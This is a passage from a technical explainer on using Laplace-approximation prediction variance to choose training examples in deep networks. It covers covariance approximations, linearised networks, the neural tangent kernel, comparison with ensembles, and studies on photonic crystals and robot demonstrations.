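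*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is closer to *Active Bias* because it ranks problems by how much the model's accuracy on them varied between epochs. Training on the top-ranked problem alone worked well, but many problems with moderate or low variance also improved results on the MATH500 benchmark by roughly 30% or more when used alone. The paper stresses that its ranking is not necessarily optimal.

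## Computing and testing the score in deep networks

The formula g'Sg applies to any classifier whose probabilities are differentiable in its parameters, including neural networks. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, also gives g. The posterior covariance S is harder to work with because it is too large to store for most networks, the curvature that defines it can be negative, and it describes only one of the many minima that training could have reached.

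### Why the covariance matrix is a problem

*Active learning for photonic crystals* (Lopez, Loh and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that is small by current standards to predict a property of a material from a 32 × 32 image of its structure. The network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by a hidden layer of 128 units and a single output. If the convolutions do not pad the edges of the image, the network has about 1.62 million parameters. S then has 2.6 trillion entries, which take up 10.6 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting a matrix of that size would be even harder than storing it.

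The curvature also changes. In logistic regression the logit is linear in the weights, so the second derivatives of an example's loss are p(1 − p)xx'. For a network, write j for the gradient of the logit in the weights. The second derivatives are then

p(1 − p)jj' + (p − y)∇²a

where y is the label (0 or 1) and ∇²a is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit. The first term never curves downwards, but the second can.

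A network with two weights, u and w, and logit uwx is enough to show this. Suppose it has one training example, x = 1 with label 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 4. The point u = w = 0 is a saddle, where the loss has a curvature of −0.25 in the direction in which both weights grow together. Inverting this curvature would give a variance of −4, which is meaningless. The minima are at u = w = 1.05 and u = w = −1.05, and both give the same predictions.

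The curvature cannot be negative at an exact minimum, but training often stops before reaching one. In *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning*, McInerney and Kallus (2024) say that two common practices, stopping training early and using a very large number of parameters, break the assumptions of the Laplace approximation.

In larger networks, different minima can also give different predictions, and a Gaussian around one minimum leaves out the others. An ensemble of separately trained networks can cover several. Daxberger and colleagues argue that a single minimum may limit the predictions less than one would expect, but their results on unfamiliar images are mixed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Laplace approximation lowered the average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76% to 69%, but hardly changed how they ranked against familiar ones. The chance of an unfamiliar image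 getting a lower confidence than a familiar one was 92.2%, compared with 92.1% for the single network and 94.0% for an ensemble. The test measured confidence after averaging over the posterior, so it provides little evidence about the variance itself.

### Approximating the curvature

The usual remedy for negative curvature is to drop the term with ∇²a. What remains is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. With the prior added, it gives

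S⁻¹ ≈ Σ p(1 − p)jj' + (1/s₀) I

This is the formula for logistic regression with the gradient j in place of the features x. The logit variance v is j'Sj, and the prediction variance is p²(1 − p)²v.

McInerney and Kallus give two arguments for dropping the term. First, a flexible network fits its training data closely, so the residual p − y is near zero. Second, even if the residuals are not small, they should average out over many examples if they have mean zero and are unrelated to ∇²a. Neither argument applies to the two-weight network, which has only one example, with a residual of −0.25 at the minimum. The logit variance there is 5.3 with the exact second derivatives and 3.3 with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

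The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the exact Hessian, so a network needs a further approximation. The table shows what each form of the matrix stores for the photonic-crystal network.

| Form of the covariance | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full, all weights | 2.6 trillion | 10.6 TB |
| Kronecker-factored, all weights | 157 million | 630 MB |
| Diagonal, all weights | 1.62 million | 6.5 MB |
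| Full, last layer only | 16,641 | 67 kB |
| Diagonal, last layer only | 129 | 0.5 kB |

The diagonal form keeps one variance per weight and ignores covariances, which can reverse the ranking of examples. In the earlier spam filter, after 48 emails that contained both "free" and "winner", the logit variance was 0.08 for an email with both words and 0.52 for an email with only one. Keeping only the diagonal of the precision matrix gives every weight a variance of 1/13, so the logit variance becomes 0.15 for the email with both words and 0.08 for the email with one.

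Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a related limitation. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights. The variance of its output is a convex function of the input, so the variance between two clusters of training data can't exceed the higher of the variances at the two clusters. This is a limitation for choosing examples because a learner might want more labels in the gap between clusters.

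Kronecker factoring lies between the diagonal and the full matrix. It treats weights in different layers as uncorrelated. For each layer, it stores one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another describing how the gradients at the outputs vary together, and it assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. It then replaces the layer's full block with the Kronecker product of the two matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Most of the 157 million numbers counted in the table belong to the hidden layer's input matrix, because that layer has 12,544 inputs. When Daxberger and colleagues measured the quality of predicted probabilities, Kronecker factoring gave a good compromise between quality and speed, and the diagonal form did significantly worse. Their experiments did not test the choice of training examples.

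Another option is to let the weights vary along only a few directions. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, use the directions with the largest curvature, which they find without forming the curvature matrix. They also compare the standard posterior, which sums the loss over the training examples, with one that averages the loss and therefore does not narrow as data accumulate. On a noisy curve with 50 training points, the standard posterior needed 31 directions before its 90% intervals covered 90% of held-out points, while the averaged version needed two. With a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, the averaged version needed three directions, while the standard one covered only about 60% of held-out points with 50 directions.

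This approximation can have good coverage and still rank examples badly. The labels have best determined the directions with the largest curvature, so fixing the other directions removes the largest uncertainties. In the spam filter, keeping only the best-determined direction leaves the score of the email with both words at 0.08 but reduces the score of the email with one word from 0.52 to 0.02. Keeping the full prior and approximating only what the labels add to it avoids this problem.

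### A Gaussian over the last layer

The simplest remedy treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and fixes the earlier layers, which leaves a logistic regression on fixed features. The regression's loss has no downward curvature, and its Gauss-Newton matrix equals the exact matrix of second derivatives. Daxberger and colleagues recommend this version, with Kronecker factoring, as the default for an already trained network. It took less computation than a Gaussian over all weights and usually gave better predictions.

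The main weakness is that an unfamiliar input can have nearly the same features as a familiar one, which makes its logit variance low.

Even a last layer can be too large when there are many classes. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations*, test a text classifier with 768 features and 150 classes, which makes 115,200 weights. Their full covariance matrix would fill 53 gigabytes. Huseljic and colleagues use one 768 × 768 matrix for all the classes instead, with

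S⁻¹ = Σ hh' + I

where h is the vector of last-layer features. This drops the factor p(1 − p), as if the labels were measurements with constant noise. The predicted probabilities then no longer affect S. A confidently classified example narrows the posterior as much as one on the decision boundary with the same features, so h'Sh measures only how well the labelled examples cover the feature space.

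### Estimating the variance without second derivatives

McInerney and Kallus avoid the matrix by changing the training objective slightly and measuring how far the prediction moves. They add λ times the network's output at the input of interest to the log posterior, for a small λ, and continue training from the MAP estimate.

The reason this works is short. Near the MAP estimate ŵ, the new objective is

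−½ (w − ŵ)'S⁻¹(w − ŵ) + λ j'w

plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives w = ŵ + λSj. The output therefore rises by λ j'Sj, and dividing the rise by λ gives the variance. Intuitively, an output that the data hold firmly in place barely moves when the objective rewards a higher value, and an output that the data leave loose moves a lot.

In the four-point example, λ = 0.1 gives a logit variance of 0.625 at x = 0, which matches the formula. At x = 4 it gives 8.3, while the formula gives 7.8, because the push is large enough that the loss is no longer quadratic. A smaller λ reduces this error, but in a large network the change may then be hard to distinguish from training noise.

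The method needs extra training for every input, which is impractical for a pool of thousands. McInerney and Kallus therefore propose a shared version that adds the average output over many inputs and trains only once. By the same derivation, the change at an input x is λ j'S j̄, where j̄ is the average gradient. This is the covariance between the prediction at x and the average prediction, which can differ a lot from the variance at x. In the four-point example, the shared version gives 0.625 at each of the inputs −2, 0 and 2, although the logit variances are 2.42, 0.625 and 2.42. Another of their variants adds the absolute outputs instead and gives 1.2, 0 and 1.2. This orders the three inputs correctly, but the middle value is wrong.

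McInerney and Kallus test the estimate on four small synthetic regression problems, using a network with 50 hidden units. Overall, it did about as well as the full matrix. On one problem with a gap in the data, its 95% intervals covered 92.5% of the test points in the gap, the same as with the exact second derivatives, compared with 88.75% for Gauss-Newton. On another problem, its intervals covered 87.5% of points from the training distribution, compared with 96.9% for the alternatives. The intervals include observation noise, so their coverage is only a rough test of the variance. They leave selecting training data to future work.

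### Why predictions use a linearised network

One can estimate the prediction variance by drawing weight vectors from the Gaussian, running the network with each and computing the variance of the predictions. In practice this often works much worse than using a linear approximation to the network. On standard regression datasets, Foong and colleagues found that linearised predictions did much better than sampled ones, which surprised them because linearising adds a second approximation. They left sampled predictions out of one of their plots because the error bars would have filled the whole figure.

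Daxberger and colleagues cite Immer and colleagues, who explain that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact matrix of second derivatives for a linearised network. A Gaussian built from this matrix therefore describes the uncertainty of the linearised network, not the original one.

The two-weight network supports this explanation. At the minimum with u = w = 1.05, the logit uw for the training example is 1.10, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.75. Under the Gauss-Newton Gaussian, u and w have a covariance of −1.24, because the labels constrain their sum but only the prior limits their difference. The average logit over samples equals the product of the means plus this covariance. It comes to −0.15, so on average the sampled networks slightly favour the wrong class for their only training example. With the exact second derivatives, the covariance is 0.21 and the average logit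 is 1.31. Linearising the network keeps the mean logit at 1.10 with either matrix.

Foong and colleagues also tested the methods on gaps in the training data. For each input feature of a dataset, they sorted the examples by that feature, removed the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On two of the datasets, both ordinary trained networks and networks with an independent Gaussian for each weight failed catastrophically in the gap. Linearised Laplace was the only method that avoided these failures and also did well on ordinary test sets. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units, with a smooth activation function because ReLU units caused problems.

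Linearising the network cannot compensate for a matrix that keeps too few directions. When Edeling and Coveney linearised the network fitted to their noisy curve, the mean prediction improved and the intervals narrowed. But with the standard posterior and 50 directions, 95% intervals covered only about 75% of held-out points after training on 100 examples, and 40% after training on 1,000.

### The Gaussian process view

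A linearised network with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process: its outputs at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between two outputs before any labels arrive is the kernel

k(x, x') = s₀ j(x)'j(x')

Researchers call the product of gradients the neural tangent kernel. The logit variance after training is

v = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹k(X, x)

where X stands for the labelled inputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between them and W is the diagonal matrix of their values of p(1 − p). The matrix inversion lemma shows that this equals j'Sj exactly. The advantage is in the size of the matrix, which now depends on the number of labels. With 2,500 labels and one output, it has 6.25 million entries, compared with 2.6 trillion for the photonic-crystal network's S. Active learners have few labels by design, so they are well placed to use this form.

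The same view exposes a weakness. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, study the search for the input with the best value of an unknown function when each evaluation is expensive. A common rule evaluates the input with the highest

f(x) + βσ(x)

where f is the predicted value, σ its standard deviation and β a positive constant. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network changes linearly in any fixed direction, and σ grows linearly too. If their sum rises in some direction, the rule always proposes a point at the edge of the search space, or infinitely far away if the space has no edge. Nothing offsets this linear growth in regression, whereas in classification the averaged probability stays below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest setting bounds on the inputs and spreading the initial evaluations at random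 within them, which helps to some degree.

With sensible bounds, the method matched or beat a Gaussian process with a conventional kernel on two standard test functions and on a search for a given image of a handwritten digit. The gain was largest on the image search, where the conventional Gaussian process did no better than random search.

### Laplace variance and ensemble variance

The variance across an ensemble of trained networks is the most common alternative to the Laplace variance. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for very wide networks, which stay close to their linearisation if training penalises the distance from the starting weights. It approximates the spread of an infinite ensemble by a Gaussian and proves that the Laplace covariance is at least as large, assuming that the covariance of the networks'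 random initial outputs is the neural tangent kernel. If that covariance is smaller, the ensemble's variance is smaller still.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and the labels have reduced its posterior variance to a fraction r of its prior variance. Each ensemble member ends at r times its random starting value plus (1 − r) times the value that the data favour, so the ensemble's variance is r² times the prior variance. This is less than the posterior variance by r − r² times the prior variance. The difference is the uncertainty due to label noise, which the ensemble leaves out because all its members train on the same labels.

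The Laplace and ensemble variances rank examples in the same order when the model has one weight, but with more than one, they weigh familiar and unfamiliar directions differently. In the spam filter, the email with one of the two words has 6.5 times the Laplace variance of the email with both, and more than 150 times the ensemble variance. An ensemble would thus favour unfamiliar combinations of features even more strongly, and could rank the examples in some pools differently. Plenk and colleagues test whether the kernel stays constant during training, on a toy problem and handwritten digits, but do not use either variance to choose data.

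### Updating the network within a batch

Huseljic and colleagues use the last-layer Gaussian to stop a learner from filling a batch with near-copies. Retraining the network after every label would also prevent this but takes too long. Instead, they request one label, update the last layer in closed form, score the pool again, and repeat until the batch is full. They then retrain the network.

The update applies the rank-one formula to S and moves the weights by

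γ S_new h (y − p)

where γ is a step size. A Bayesian update would use γ = 1. In their tests, this changed the predictions much less than retraining did, and they settled on γ = 10. Leaving out p(1 − p) may explain part of the gap. That factor is never above 0.25, so where the data outweigh the prior, their matrix overstates the precision at least fourfold.

With that setting, the updated networks came close to the accuracy of retrained ones. With 1,000 starting labels, the update was roughly 1,700 times as fast as retraining. A rival method draws 10,000 weight vectors from the same Gaussian and reweights them by how well they predict the new labels. It did much worse, and on the three hardest datasets it left the network less accurate than it was before the update.

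The active learning experiments cover three image datasets (everyday objects, snacks and textures) and three text datasets, with between 10 and 150 classes. The image classifiers start from a pretrained vision network and the text classifiers from BERT, a pretrained language model. Each run begins with b randomly chosen labeled examples and adds b more in each of 20 rounds, choosing from 1,000 random candidates. Results are averaged over 30 runs. Huseljic and colleagues test the margin and a score from BADGE, a method that selects examples with large loss gradients and normally uses clustering to keep a batch varied.

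Updating after each label gave higher accuracy than taking the top b examples by margin, mostly in the early rounds, when redundancy does the most harm. It also beat BADGE's own clustering. This is good evidence that a last-layer Gaussian is accurate enough to replace retraining within a batch. The covariance matrix S affects the choice only by determining how the weights change after each label. Neither score contains S, so these results don't test prediction variance as a score.

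The approach also prevents several annotators from working on a batch at the same time, because the learner needs each label before it can choose the next example. A learner that ranked by prediction variance would not have to wait, because the update to S does not use the label. However, the exact formula gives only weak protection against copies. If an example on the decision boundary has a logit variance of 0.5, labelling it reduces the variance of an identical copy by only 11%. Without the factor p(1 − p), the reduction is a third, so the cruder matrix protects better against copies.

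*Gone Fishing* (Ash et al., 2021) also chooses a whole batch before any labels arrive. It searches for the batch that minimizes the Fisher information ratio for a network's last layer, first adding too many examples and then removing the least useful ones. This ratio measures how the batch's labels would affect predictions across the whole pool, so minimizing it is closer to A-optimality than to ranking examples by their own variance.

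Huseljic and colleagues also estimate how much room for improvement remains. They draw 2,000 random batches, update the network on each using its true labels, and keep the batch that most improves accuracy on validation data. This procedure can't be used in practice because it needs the labels in advance, but it consistently beat every practical method they tested. One of those methods, which picks typical examples from clusters, came close in the early rounds.

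### Ranking photonic crystals by last-layer variance

The study by Lopez and colleagues is the most direct test of the highest-variance rule in a deep network. The network predicts the size of the band gap for 11,376 two-dimensional photonic crystals. A photonic crystal is a material with a repeating structure that can block light of certain frequencies, and its band gap is the range of frequencies it blocks. The labels come from a simulation that requires a lot of computation, rather than from a human annotator.

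The learner starts with 50 random crystals. In each round it retrains the network from scratch, computes the last-layer variance of every remaining crystal and requests simulations for the 50 with the highest variance, until it has 2,500 labeled crystals. The baseline uses the same network and training but chooses crystals at random. Over ten runs, the variance rule needed an average of 935 labels to reach the error that random choice reached with 2,500. Random choice thus needed 2.7 times as many labels (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9).

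Lopez and colleagues also ranked the crystals by the variance across an ensemble of ten networks. The two rules gave similar errors throughout, although the ensemble took about ten times as much computation. The two scores predicted about equally well which crystals the network would get wrong.

Their covariance is diagonal, and they learn it during training instead of computing it from the curvature. The difference is smaller than it sounds. For fixed features, minimising their loss gives each last-layer weight a variance of

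1/(1 + 2m)

where m is the sum of that feature's squared values over the training examples, or the average if the training loss is an average. With the sum, this is exactly the diagonal Laplace approximation for squared error. The main difference is that the loss also penalises the variance of the output at the training examples, which encourages the earlier layers to produce features for which it is low. A Laplace approximation added after training has no such influence on the features.

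The diagonal form caused no visible trouble here, despite the weaknesses shown by the spam filter and by Foong and colleagues' proof. That proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and the extra layers here may have learned features that avoid the problem. The batches did not fill up with copies either. The chosen crystals were slightly more clustered overall than random ones, but each was further from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

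The task is regression with noise-free labels, which is the most favourable setting for the rule. No label is close to random, and the output variance needs no factor for the slope of the sigmoid, so there is no linearisation error at the last layer. The result supports j'Sj as a guide to where a network lacks data, but it does not test the factor p²(1 − p)², which applies only in classification. The study also does not compare j'Sj with a simple measure of distance between features, which might have done as well.

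### Choosing demonstrations for robots

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a related score to decide which demonstrations a robot should learn from next. The robot's policy is a network that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state, and outputs movements. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process over the policy's internal features:

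k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where z contains the features of the new situation, Z those of the existing demonstrations, K the kernel values between the demonstrations and λ is a small constant.

This has the same form as the logit variance above, with constant noise in place of W⁻¹. If the kernel were the inner product of the features, the score would be a last-layer Laplace variance for squared error. Keller and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between features, so the score levels off at 1 far from the demonstrations. An extreme outlier therefore scores no higher than any other unfamiliar situation, whereas under j'Sj its score would keep growing.

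One experiment compared the score with the disagreement between two separately trained policies on ten simulated household tasks. In each round, the learner requested a few demonstrations, favoring situations where the policy was uncertain, and fine-tuned the policy on those demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations by the score, which needs only one policy, worked about as well as choosing them by disagreement. The score was up to 44 times faster to set up in each round and up to 50 times faster to compute.

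Keller and colleagues caution that these tasks mainly test whether a score can identify which tasks the demonstrations cover poorly. Differences between situations within a task are harder to assess, because the same policy in the same situation may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
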